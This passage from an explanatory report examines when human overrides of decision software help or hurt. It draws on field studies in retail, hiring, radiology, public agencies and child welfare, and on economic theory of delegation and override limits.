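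The two estimates are almost identical in standardised units (0.116 and 0.115), so the 18-point gap between them must come mainly from how the paper converts them into percentages, rather than from overrides. The 37% also compares districts that followed the system with districts that did not have it. To estimate the effect of the pharmacists' overrides, the researchers would need an instrument that changed how often pharmacists overrode the system in districts that already used it.

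### Why experience may not settle it

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) prove in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that, without an experiment, a person may never learn how good a system is, even after years of working with it. In their model, a person repeatedly decides whether to act, such as whether to perform a biopsy, after seeing a machine's recommendation. A doctor can learn whether the patient was ill only by performing the biopsy. The doctor then uses the result to update their belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

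Suppose the doctor, unaided, detects illness in 85% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 15% of healthy ones. The machine is either better than the doctor, with rates of 90% and 10%, or worse, with 80% and 20%. The doctor does not know which, and follows the machine only while it seems more likely to be better than worse.

The machine is in fact better, and 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The doctor follows it and biopsies 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. Each confirmed illness multiplies the doctor's odds that the machine is better by 90/80, or 1.125, and each false alarm multiplies them by 10/20, or 0.5. There are as many false alarms as confirmed illnesses, so the doctor loses trust in the machine. The machine also correctly clears 810 healthy patients, which would be strong evidence in its favour, but the doctor never confirms that they were healthy.

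Eventually the doctor goes back to relying on their own judgement. They now biopsy some healthy patients whom the machine would have spared, so they see how often it is right, gradually regain trust in it and return to following it. The cycle repeats forever. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that this happens when the machine is better than the doctor and few enough cases require action. With these numbers, the limit is about 40% of patients.

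If the machine is worse than the doctor and illness is common, affecting more than about 60% of patients in this example, the doctor may instead become permanently convinced that the machine is better. Most biopsies then confirm an illness, which counts in the machine's favour, and too few patients are healthy to reveal its false alarms.

So people may keep overriding a good system without having any aversion to algorithms. However, the doctor in the model ignores some evidence of the machine's accuracy, namely the number of patients it clears. One remedy is a trial period in which the doctor decides alone and records what the machine would have recommended. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who keeps doing this always learns the truth in the long run, but must work without the machine's help until then.

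### Overrides in the training data

Many systems learn from the results of past decisions, so an override affects later recommendations. If the strawberry manager cuts an order from 40 to 30 and sells out, the system records sales of 30. Software that treats sales as demand will then propose fewer punnets next time, and the manager's cut will seem justified. Raising an order can improve the data. With 60 punnets on the shelf, the shop can observe demand between 40 and 60, which it could not have done with the software's order of 40.

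The Sierra Leone system retrains every quarter on consumption that followed the actual allocations, including any that pharmacists changed. If a pharmacist halves a clinic's supply and the clinic runs out, its low consumption becomes part of the data for the next forecast. Chung and colleagues reduce this risk by pulling the forecasts for clinics with poor data towards an estimate based on the local population.

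A bail algorithm can learn only from defendants whom judges released. If judges routinely detain people without a telephone number, no one can tell from the data how many of them would have come to court. But judges also released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, which produced outcomes that no one could have observed if the court had always followed the algorithm. Overrides can also leave too few of a system's decisions in place to judge it by their outcomes, and Amazon has complained that it cannot measure accuracy unless its system's decisions are enforced.

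An organisation can learn from its overrides only if it stores the original recommendation, the person's decision and the result. If the strawberry chain keeps only the final order of 60, it cannot tell that the manager changed the system's recommendation.

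## Do overrides cost more than they gain?

Combining a person with an AI system lowers performance on average if the AI alone does better than the person, and raises it if the person alone does better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found this pattern by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. A successor by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI.

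The table gives both sets of averages, using the split by relative ability that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports. The unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual results. A value of −0.5 means the combination did worse by half a standard deviation.

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
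| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | – |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | – |

The last row best fits a firm that buys optimisation software because it expects the software to beat its staff. The first row can mislead such a firm, because staff may improve a great deal with the software's help and still do worse than the software alone.

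The 2026 figures are less relevant to ordering and pricing systems than the 2024 ones, because Vaccaro and colleagues left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because the higher score is partly due to luck. Results varied widely in both editions. More than 90% of the variation in the 2026 results reflects real differences between experiments, so the conditions matter more than the average. For example, combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

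### Car parts, new and old

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profit at a US retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software used product histories, local car registrations and the weather to recommend which underperforming products to remove from each shop. The company's buyers, or merchants, overrode more than half of these recommendations.

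Their hesitation is understandable, because drivers who need a part will not wait for it and a typical part sells about once a year. But unsold stock is expensive. Suppose a part costs the retailer £40 and earns a £20 margin when it sells. The company estimated the yearly cost of holding stock at 25% of the purchase price, which is £10 for this part. Keeping it for a year is therefore profitable only if the chance of selling it is above one half.

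For each product in the trial, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the shops, chosen at random, and the merchant in the rest. After 12 months, the overrides had reduced profit on the flagged products by 5.77%.

Overrides raised profit by more than 23% on growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The overall result was still negative because most car parts are mature or in decline.

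New parts have little sales history for software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts from the manufacturer, so the retailer's own records contain almost no sales of these parts. The merchants can ask their suppliers what is selling, and interviews confirmed that they often do.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The software only proposed removals, so every override meant keeping a product. A rule against removing new products might have earned about the same 23% without anyone calling a supplier. Either way, the retailer had good reason to trust its software on old products but not on new ones.

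### Information that does not help

Recruiters also have information that software lacks, since they read CVs and interview applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters could see the rating and hire whomever they liked.

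The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. They compared 445 recruiters, who had hired 91,000 people from about 400,000 applicants. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar ratings. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Early departures are expensive for these firms, because the median worker stays only 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training.

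This study was observational, and its data do not include job offers, so a hire looks like an exception if every green applicant turned the job down and the recruiter then hired a yellow one. A recruiter may also have faced an unusually weak set of green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues ran further checks to limit both problems, but the evidence is still weaker than that from the retailer's randomised trial. It also concerns recruiters' overall records, so a recruiter who made many exceptions may have made some good ones.

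Still, the study suggests that extra information justifies an override only if it predicts the outcome the organisation cares about and the person gives it the right weight. A supplier's report that a part is selling well bears directly on future sales, while an interview may reveal little about whether someone will still be in the job after three months. The weaker bail judges similarly gave weight to facts that predicted little. The recruiters may also have had less reason to care, because they were unlikely to manage the people they hired.

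People can also use their discretion in the wrong places. In a field experiment described in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, store managers put off orders that their ordering software recommended and placed orders when it recommended none. When they ordered on its advice, they tended to increase the quantity. They followed the software least where it was most precise, and most where it was least precise and their own judgement could have added most. The study calls this a "compliance trap". Managers probably rely on themselves when demand is steady because it looks easy to predict, and defer to the software when demand is erratic because it looks hard to predict.

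The strawberry shop shows why this pattern is expensive. Raising the order from 40 punnets to 60 costs an average of £20 when demand can be anything from 10 to 60. If demand is steadier and the software can narrow the range to 34–44, the best order is still 40, but raising it to 60 costs £36 because almost all of the extra punnets are thrown away. A manager who overrides on steady days and accepts the 40 on erratic ones incurs the larger loss and also fails to order extra for the school fair.

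### Case files in Peru

The strongest evidence in favour of human discretion comes from public agencies. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare sanctions against firms. Managers had always decided which analyst got which case. In 2023, the agency let an algorithm assign cases to 56 randomly chosen analysts, while managers assigned cases to another 39. The algorithm filled each analyst's available time based on each case's expected processing time, complexity and legal deadline.

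The analysts had 1,405 cases and completed about 40% by the end of the year. Those with algorithmic lists were an estimated 5.0 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time, or about 42 of their 833 cases. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to no effect. Without adjustment for case and analyst characteristics, the estimated loss is 4.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5. A test that reshuffled the analysts between groups 1,000 times gave a p-value of 0.07. A loss is therefore likely but not firmly established.

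The loss seems to have come from complex cases. Under the algorithm, they became about 9 percentage points less likely to finish on time, while simple cases were almost unaffected. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts were 15 points more likely than others to receive a complex case, but under the algorithm the gap was only 3 points.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute this to managers' unrecorded knowledge of their staff, such as who writes well and who is reliable under pressure. That may be part of the explanation, but the analysts' experience measured in the study was in the agency's records. Software could have used it to match complex cases with experienced analysts, so a better algorithm might remove some of the managers' advantage.

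The algorithm was also at a disadvantage because the agency ran it in June, before hiring 34 of the analysts, and so could not know who would receive their lists. The managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider and may have assigned cases more carefully than they normally would. The agency also cancelled seven of the 46 lists that managers were meant to fill, but only two of the 58 algorithmic ones.

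Nobody in this experiment overrode the algorithm. One group relied only on the managers' judgement and the other only on the algorithm, so the 5-point loss came from enforcing this algorithm. A manager who could see the algorithm's list and move a few complex cases might have done better than either. The agency also tried a lighter form of automation, showing suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases. Analysts were about 4 points more likely to finish those cases on time. The gain was larger for cases that managers had assigned, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

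### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see how staff respond when a recommendation is wrong. The county's risk model scores each report from 1 to 20. Faulty database queries caused the software to treat some facts about families as zero, so it displayed different scores from those the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed decisions on 11,802 reports.

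At the time, the software marked the highest-risk reports as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. Workers were more likely to turn down a report marked by mistake than one marked correctly, but they still sent 57% of the wrongly marked reports for investigation, compared with 66% of all marked reports.

The hotline workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they took up almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest. The hotline workers' choices therefore matched the judgement of colleagues who had visited the homes, as well as the corrected score.

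The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the software. They heard the calls and could look up each family's history in a database that held the correct facts, so an alarming report may have persuaded them whatever the score was. They had also learned the job before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, with a score always on the screen, would do as well.

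This gain differs in kind from the one on new car parts, because the correct facts were already in the county's own database and a working query would have supplied them to the model. Human review protected against a software fault, and such protection is most valuable when nobody knows about the fault. A trial of overrides run while the software works properly will underestimate this value.

### Large changes and small ones

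Many companies let planners adjust the software's demand forecast before placing orders. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined such adjustments at four supply-chain companies. Large adjustments improved accuracy more than small ones did. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve the forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism.

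A later synthesis, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones, especially large ones, typically improved them.

A large change is more likely than a small one to have a reason behind it. A planner who halves a forecast has probably heard that a customer is leaving, while one who trims it by 3% may only want to look attentive. Planners are also discouraged from making large changes because they lose more money if they are wrong. In the strawberry shop, with no private information, adding 2 punnets to the recommended 40 loses 20p a day, while adding 20 loses £20, a hundred times as much. If planners often made large changes on a whim, those changes would have shown very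 poor results in these data.

The size of an override is only a rough guide to its quality, however, since the same 20-punnet increase can be right one day and wrong the next. A firm that allowed only large changes would also encourage managers to inflate small ones.

The direction of a change may be just as informative. The planners erred more when they raised forecasts, the store managers inflated their orders, and the car-parts merchants kept products that the software recommended removing. In all three cases people leaned towards too much stock, possibly because an empty shelf brings complaints while the cost of excess stock is spread over a year's accounts. But a firm should check that its software includes the full cost of an empty shelf before it treats this tendency as a bias.

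### Time spent choosing

An override can lose money even if the decision is no worse, because deciding takes time. This time is the cost c in the formula V = s × g − c, and it is easy to overlook. *Forecast value added in demand planning* describes adjusting forecasts as expensive and time-consuming. If a shop manager earns £12 an hour and spends two minutes deciding whether to add 2 punnets, that time costs 40p, twice as much as the mistake.

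Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied this cost in radiology, using 2.4 million diagnoses. Each doctor was expected to read a queue of scans in order of arrival. Zipkin (2017), in *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*, reports that doctors left this order more than 42% of the time. They liked to group similar scans and to pick those that looked quick, and they did so more often as they gained experience.

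Because doctors chose which scans to move, the researchers needed an instrument, like the rule about written reasons in the strawberry chain. They used the presence in a doctor's queue of a scan that was obviously quick or similar to the last one, which tempted the doctor to break the order. New scans arrived in the queues at random, so chance determined which doctors faced this temptation.

Leaving the order slowed doctors down. Health Imaging, a trade publication, quotes an estimate that it lengthened reading times by 13%. It also quotes the researchers' calculation that keeping to the order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profit by 3%. The appendix to the published article gives somewhat lower estimates of the slowdown. In most versions, leaving the order added 8–10% to reading time before the model accounted for experience, and about 5% once it also accounted for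 differences between hospitals.

Doctors read a scan faster when it happened to follow another of the same type in the queue, but when they went looking for a similar scan, they lost more time than they gained. In one set of estimates in the appendix to Ibanez and colleagues' paper, reading a similar scan out of order saved about 3% of the time per scan, while leaving the order added about 9%. The reading is the same whether doctors find the similar scan next in the queue or go looking for it, so much of the difference is probably the time they spend searching the queue and choosing. Picking the scan that looked quickest added about 5% on top of the 9%.

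Experienced doctors lost less time when they departed from the assigned order, but they also did so more often. The doctors were right that grouping similar scans helps, but they lost time by doing the sorting themselves. Software could save much of that time by grouping the scans before the doctor sees them.

The other studies mostly leave out the time spent deciding. At the car-parts retailer, merchants had already reviewed a product before the trial overruled them in some shops, so the 5.77% loss does not include their hours. The Peruvian experiment counted the cases analysts finished, but not the time managers spent assigning them. Including that time would make the merchants' overrides look worse and reduce the managers' advantage over the algorithm.

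### Profit, speed and fairness

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The retailer's trial measured profit, which combines sales, margins and the cost of stock. The radiology study measured reading time, so a doctor who moved a worrying scan to the front would appear slow even if the patient benefited.

A narrow measure can make an override look like a mistake when the person was pursuing a different goal. The recruiters, for instance, might have knowingly hired people who would leave early but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues tested this with data on output per hour, which some of the firms recorded and which covered about a quarter of all hires. They found no sign that recruiters who made more exceptions hired more productive workers.

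In Peru, Ferreira and Cermeño León found no sign that faster work came with lower quality. Fines and the number and outcome of appeals were similar however the case had been assigned. The agency had also wanted to share the work out more equally, and the algorithm did so. The researchers found no evidence that more equal workloads made analysts more productive, but an agency might still decide that the added fairness is worth a drop of 5 percentage points in the share of cases it finishes on time.

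Fairness to the people affected is a separate matter. In Allegheny County, the share of reports workers took up fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children after the county introduced the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the model added to racial disparities. Workers' decisions on the reports the model rated highest-risk also did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

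In Kentucky's bail courts, by contrast, the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores, according to a study by Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. This was partly because judges more often overrode a low or moderate score when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with a larger White population also followed the scores more closely, so the gap would have grown even if every judge had treated Black and White defendants alike.

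## Why limit overrides instead of allowing or banning them all?

The car-parts merchants lost money by overruling the software on old parts and made money by overruling it on new ones. A retailer that had to allow or ban all overrides would either accept the losses or give up the gains. Economists were studying this kind of problem long before firms bought optimisation software, because it arises whenever a manager knows more than head office but wants something slightly different.

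The theory of delegation usually starts from Bengt Holmström's 1977 PhD thesis, according to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018). In his model, a worker knows the best decision and the firm does not. The firm announces which decisions it will accept, and the worker picks the one they like best from that set. The worker has free choice if the set contains every possible decision, and overrides are banned if it contains only one. Between these extremes, the firm might accept a range of decisions or a short list.

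### A worked example

Suppose the best decision, θ (theta), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the worker knows θ, and the worker prefers θ + b, where b is a constant bias. The firm's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and θ, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

Under free choice, the worker always misses θ by b, and the firm's loss is b².

If the firm bans overrides, its best fixed decision is 1/2. The average squared distance between 1/2 and θ is 1/12, or about 0.083.

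Now suppose the firm accepts anything up to a limit, c. The worker chooses θ + b if that is below c, and otherwise chooses c. The average loss is

L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The term (c − b)b² is the loss from values of θ for which the worker can choose the action they want. The rest of the loss comes from higher values, for which the worker has to choose c. As c rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With this limit, the loss is b² − (4/3)b³. The formula holds for b up to 1/2. When b = 1/2, the limit is also 1/2 and the worker always chooses it, so the limit has the same effect as a ban.

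| Rule | Average loss if b = 0.2 | Average loss if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Fixed decision of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Best upper limit (0.8 or 0.6) | 0.029 | 0.075 |

When b is 0.4, enforcement does better than free override, and limited override does better than both. A firm that compared only the first two would choose enforcement and miss the better rule.

If b = 0.2, for example, the limit of 0.8 changes the decision only when θ is above 0.6. In those cases θ averages 0.8, so the limit is right on average, whereas a worker with free choice would always go 0.2 too high. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) give the general rule that the firm should set the limit at the decision it would make if it knew only that the worker wanted to go at least that high.

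The strawberry shop shows the same pattern with losses in pounds instead of squared errors. Suppose the manager knows each day's demand exactly but always orders 20 punnets too many. Compared with a perfect order, this costs £40 a day. The software's fixed order of 40 costs £30 a day, because it doesn't use the manager's knowledge. If head office lets the manager order anything up to 47, the cost falls to about £27.

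### Beyond the simplest case

Holmström proved that no other set of decisions beats a range in the worked example. In 1991 Melumad and Shibano let the bias vary with θ. Ball and Gao recount that a range is still best unless the bias changes steeply, in which case the firm should offer just two decisions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) covered many more distributions of θ and kinds of bias, and showed that a range is best when the worker's preferences are close enough to the firm's. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studied a related model of repeated decisions and found that a limit is the best rule for almost all distributions if the bias is small.

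According to *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), economists have used these results to explain why firms cap managers' spending, regulators set price ceilings and trade agreements specify maximum tariffs. The paper also shows that a firm can benefit from discretion even when b is above 1/2, by linking two decisions so that the worker's choice in one restricts their choice in the other.

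### What the firm has to know

An upper limit helps only if workers tend to choose values that are too high. If the worker prefers θ − 0.4, an upper limit of 0.6 never affects them and the firm's loss stays at 0.160, almost twice the loss from a ban. The store managers who inflated their orders would need an upper limit, while Zara's country managers, who liked to cut prices, would need a lower limit.

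A firm that knows the size of the bias but not its direction can set both limits. In the worked example with b = 0.4, it would accept decisions from 0.4 to 0.6. The extra limit does no harm, because a worker who leans upwards never wants to go below 0.4 and one who leans downwards never wants to go above 0.6. The loss is 0.075 either way.

Misjudging the size of the bias causes a larger loss. If the firm sets an upper limit of 0.6 for a worker whose bias is only 0.2, its loss is 0.040, no better than under free choice. For an unbiased worker, the same limit causes a loss of 0.021 where there would have been none. A firm might therefore want a different limit for each worker, but it may not know each worker's bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that one limit for everybody is best if the firm's losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error.

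Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, proposes limiting the total instead of each decision. A school can let a teacher give any grades that average 3.0, and a firm can let a supervisor divide a $150,000 bonus pool in any way. A teacher who wants to raise everyone's grades cannot, but can still give the best students the best grades. This works for any constant bias, in either direction.

Suppose one manager orders for five strawberry shops and must order exactly 200 punnets a day. They can send 60 to the shop beside the school fair, but only by sending 20 fewer in total to the other four. The rule allows a large correction where one is needed. It fails in a heatwave, when all five shops need more. It also fails if the manager's bias is not constant. As Frankel notes, a fixed average does not stop a teacher from giving every student a B.

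### The rare large correction

In the worked example θ never exceeds 1, so the best upper limit is never off by more than b, but real demand has no such ceiling. The limit of 47 punnets saves the strawberry shop about £13 a day compared with free choice. If a street festival occasionally brings in 300 customers, though, the shop with the limit misses 253 sales and loses £759 that day, compared with £40 under free choice. If festivals happen more often than about once every 55 trading days, the shop is better off with no limit.

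One solution is to accept very large changes but not moderate ones. Ball and Gao point out that the best set of decisions may contain a gap if high values of θ become rare quickly enough. For example, the shop could accept orders up to 47 and orders above 200. A manager who just wants 20 extra punnets would not order more than 200 to get them, but a manager who expected a festival would. The demand planners' large changes also had a better record than their small ones. However, the gap has to be wide enough that nobody inflates an order to get past it.

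Another solution is to limit the number of overrides instead of their size.

### When to use a limited number of overrides

A person with an override budget has to decide whether to use an override today or save it. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the person should use it only if today's gain is at least as large as the value of saving it. That value is how much more the person can expect to gain over the remaining periods with the override than without it.

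Suppose the strawberry manager has an override budget for a week that runs from Tuesday to Saturday. On half of all days, the software's order is already right. On the other half, an override would gain between £0 and £60, with every amount equally likely, and the manager knows the amount before ordering. The table shows the smallest gain that justifies an override.

| Day | One override left | Two overrides left |
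|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | £33 | £18 |
| Wednesday | £29 | £13 |
| Thursday | £23 | £7 |
| Friday | £15 | Any gain |
| Saturday | Any gain | Any gain |

The figures come from working backwards from Saturday. An override left over on Saturday night is worthless, so any gain is enough to justify using it that day. On Friday, a saved override has an even chance of earning £30 on average the next day, so it is worth £15. On Thursday it is worth £23, because the manager would have two more days to find a good use for it.

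Used in this way, one override a week earns an average of £36 and two earn £58, compared with £75 for unlimited overrides. Two overrides capture more than three-quarters of the possible gain. If a manager with unlimited overrides also adds 20 punnets on every other day, just to fill the shelves, and loses £20 each time, the weekly gain falls from £75 to £25. Limiting that manager to two overrides a week could more than double the gain.

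But this works only if the manager gives up the worthless overrides first. A manager who believes that full shelves sell more strawberries may use the budget to keep shelves full. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, the person sees every gain correctly and wants what is best overall, so a budget can only reduce the total gain. Their model explains how people should ration overrides when something else, such as a housing shortage, limits the number. The case for imposing a budget depends on the bias and error that their model leaves out.

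The more unequal the gains from overriding, the more reason a person has to wait. If most overrides gain a little and a few gain an enormous amount, the person should save them for the exceptional cases. In simulations with two periods and one override, the best policy used the override in the first period about 34% of the time when very large gains were rarest, and less than 1% of the time when they were most common relative to typical gains. The overall scale of the gains makes no difference, so two offices should ration their overrides the same way even if one deals in hundreds of pounds and the other in millions.

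### Homelessness services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from St. Louis, Missouri, for 2008–2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offers more support. At the time, the city had no formula for these decisions and no official override budget.

The researchers therefore had to reconstruct a default. They trained a decision tree, with at most four questions per household, to predict placements from 34 facts such as age, income and calls to the hotline. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override. By this measure, caseworkers overrode the default in 21.3% of cases, although some of these may be prediction errors rather than real overrides.

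An earlier study of the same city, *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), suggests that some of these overrides did good. The researchers estimated how much each household would benefit from transitional housing instead of shelter, mainly by staying out of homelessness services later. Households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had larger estimated benefits than randomly chosen households, although the caseworkers could not see the estimates. But the households they moved down to shelter did not have unusually small estimated benefits. Caseworkers therefore seem to have been better at spotting who would gain from a scarce place than who could do without one.

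If caseworkers were rationing their overrides, they should have moved more households up when places became free. The records partly support this. When 4.4 more households (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker moved a household down were 19% lower. The odds of moving a household up were 10% higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

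Caseworkers also overrode the default more on Mondays, when the odds were 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday, and more in October, when the federal financial year starts, than in several later months. People with a budget that renews each week or year might well use it early. But households that wait over a weekend may also differ from those that arrive midweek, and Pokharel and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations. They also found no evidence that the number of free places mattered more as the financial year went on. The study shows that overrides respond to capacity, but they probably would even if caseworkers never thought of them as a budget.

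### Less authority, less effort

So far we have assumed that the worker already knows the best decision. In practice, somebody has to gather information first, such as by ringing the supplier or checking the date of the school fair. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that people put less effort into this if someone else can overrule them. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of projects. If the boss has the final say and learns enough to choose, the subordinate's work is wasted. A subordinate who has the final say investigates more, but the boss loses control over the choice.

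This objection weakens the case for limits when the bias is large. In the worked example, if the worker's own loss is the squared distance between the choice and θ + b, learning θ reduces that loss by 0.083 under free choice. With b = 0.2 and a limit of 0.8, learning θ still reduces it by 0.062. With b = 0.4 and a limit of 0.6, the reduction is only 0.003, because the worker will choose 0.6 anyway unless θ is below 0.2. If the worker therefore stops learning θ and always chooses 0.6, the firm's loss is 0.093, compared with 0.083 under a ban. So with this larger bias, the limit beats a ban only if the worker can learn θ with almost no effort.

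But some limits increase effort. Ball and Gao show that if the bias is small and gathering information takes effort, the firm should forbid decisions close to the one an uninformed worker would choose. Workers who have not investigated must then settle for something they like less, which gives them a reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that full authority can make workers lazier if they have a comfortable option that harms the firm and needs no investigation, and that ruling out this option restores their effort.

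A firm can also let workers act without approval but make it difficult for itself to reverse their decisions. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The firm steps in only when a decision would do serious damage, so workers' effort and the firm's control are both somewhere between their levels when workers have full authority and when they have none.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the boss in this model with an AI system. The AI finds the firm's best option with a certain probability and otherwise finds nothing. The person can also search, and a more thorough search takes more effort. Whichever of them has authority uses its own option if it has found one, and otherwise uses the other's.

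The table applies their formulas to a firm that earns £100 from its best option and £80 from the person's favourite. The person likes the firm's best option half as much as their own favourite. Without the AI, they would search until they found that favourite.

| How often the AI finds the best option | How often the person finds their favourite, if the person decides | The same, if the AI decides | Firm's profit, if the person decides | Firm's profit, if the AI decides |
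|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | £80 | £80 |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | £72 | £69 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | £80 | £83 |
| Always | 50% | 0% | £90 | £100 |

An AI that finds the best option 40% of the time makes this firm worse off, whether the person or the AI makes the final decision, because the person searches less. The firm should let the person decide while the AI is mediocre and switch to the AI once it is good. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may even prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best it could have, or one whose suggestions the person dislikes, because this keeps the person searching.

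These results hold only if effort responds strongly to the AI's quality. If effort responds only weakly, a better AI always raises profit. The experiment with professional recruiters fits a milder version of the argument, since the better of the two imperfect tools brought neither a detectable gain nor a clear loss.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that a firm can also lose when the person who decides becomes better informed, if the algorithm's prediction favours the option that this person likes less. Suppose the strawberry manager likes large orders and will order 60 punnets whenever the chance of a school fair is above 10%, although the shop gains from the larger order only if the chance is above 25%. If the manager has heard nothing, they put the chance at 5% and accept the software's order of 40. A rumour raises their estimate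 to 15%, so they order 60, which costs the shop an average of £8.

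## What happened when firms limited which overrides took effect?

In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues published results from their experiment at the vending company, which runs more than 59,000 machines and stocks 4,000 products. They randomly assigned the 553 workers to three groups. One group could override the restocking software freely, one could not override it at all, and one could override it only by reducing at most two products per machine.

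| Rule | Effect on stock | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

The limit therefore preserved about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without the loss of sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to workers picking more suitable products when they could make only two reductions. They checked this by using instrumental variables to estimate local average treatment effects, which here means the average effect of the overrides that workers made only because their group's rule allowed them.

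Whether limited override is also better than a ban depends on the value of the stock reduction. Suppose a machine holds £300 of stock and sells £10,000 of snacks a year at a 40% margin, and that holding stock costs 25% of its value a year. Free overrides would save about £1.50 in holding costs but lose £48 in margin. Limited overrides would save about £1, before counting the workers' time, and a 0.02% fall in sales would cancel that saving. The saving would be larger if many snacks passed their sell-by date, or if a better product could use the freed space. On figures like these, the experiment is much stronger evidence for choosing limited override over free override than for choosing it over a ban.

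The gains were largest for experienced workers, high-incentive products and growth-stage products. The car-parts merchants also did best with new products. The incentive result suggests that people choose their overrides more carefully when they have a stake in the sale, but the company may also have set the highest incentives on products where workers' knowledge was most useful.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated a personalised policy, which increased the probability of a sale by 9.1%. No worker has restocked a machine under this policy, and a policy chosen because it does well in past data usually does somewhat worse when a company adopts it. The 9.1% is not comparable with the 1.19% in the table because it refers to the probability of a sale, not the amount sold.

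### How Zalando sets a discount

The vending workers decided for themselves which overrides to give up, whereas Zalando, the online fashion retailer, used a forecast to decide. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments there. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

Every product at Zalando starts at full price. Software later sets a discount between 0% and 70% and recalculates it each week. It forecasts how many items will sell in each country at 15 possible discounts, and an optimiser picks the discounts with the highest predicted profit that meet a revenue target. Guardrails cap the discount and the weekly price change, because forecasts are less reliable for prices far from those the company has tried. By September 2024 the system covered about 900,000 articles in 25 countries, according to *Setting optimal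 prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024).

The software's price takes effect unless someone overrides it. Category managers, who handle categories such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a larger discount but not a smaller one. They always propose the same discount for every country, because an average category contains about 39,000 products and setting separate national prices would be too much work. Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only that the overall level of discounts suits the country's targets, so nobody reviews the individual prices.

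Category managers follow fashion closely and may notice that a style is going out of favour before it appears in the sales data. In interviews, managers told Huelden and colleagues that they used discounts to clear excess stock. The managers also distrusted the algorithm, partly because they could not see how it worked.

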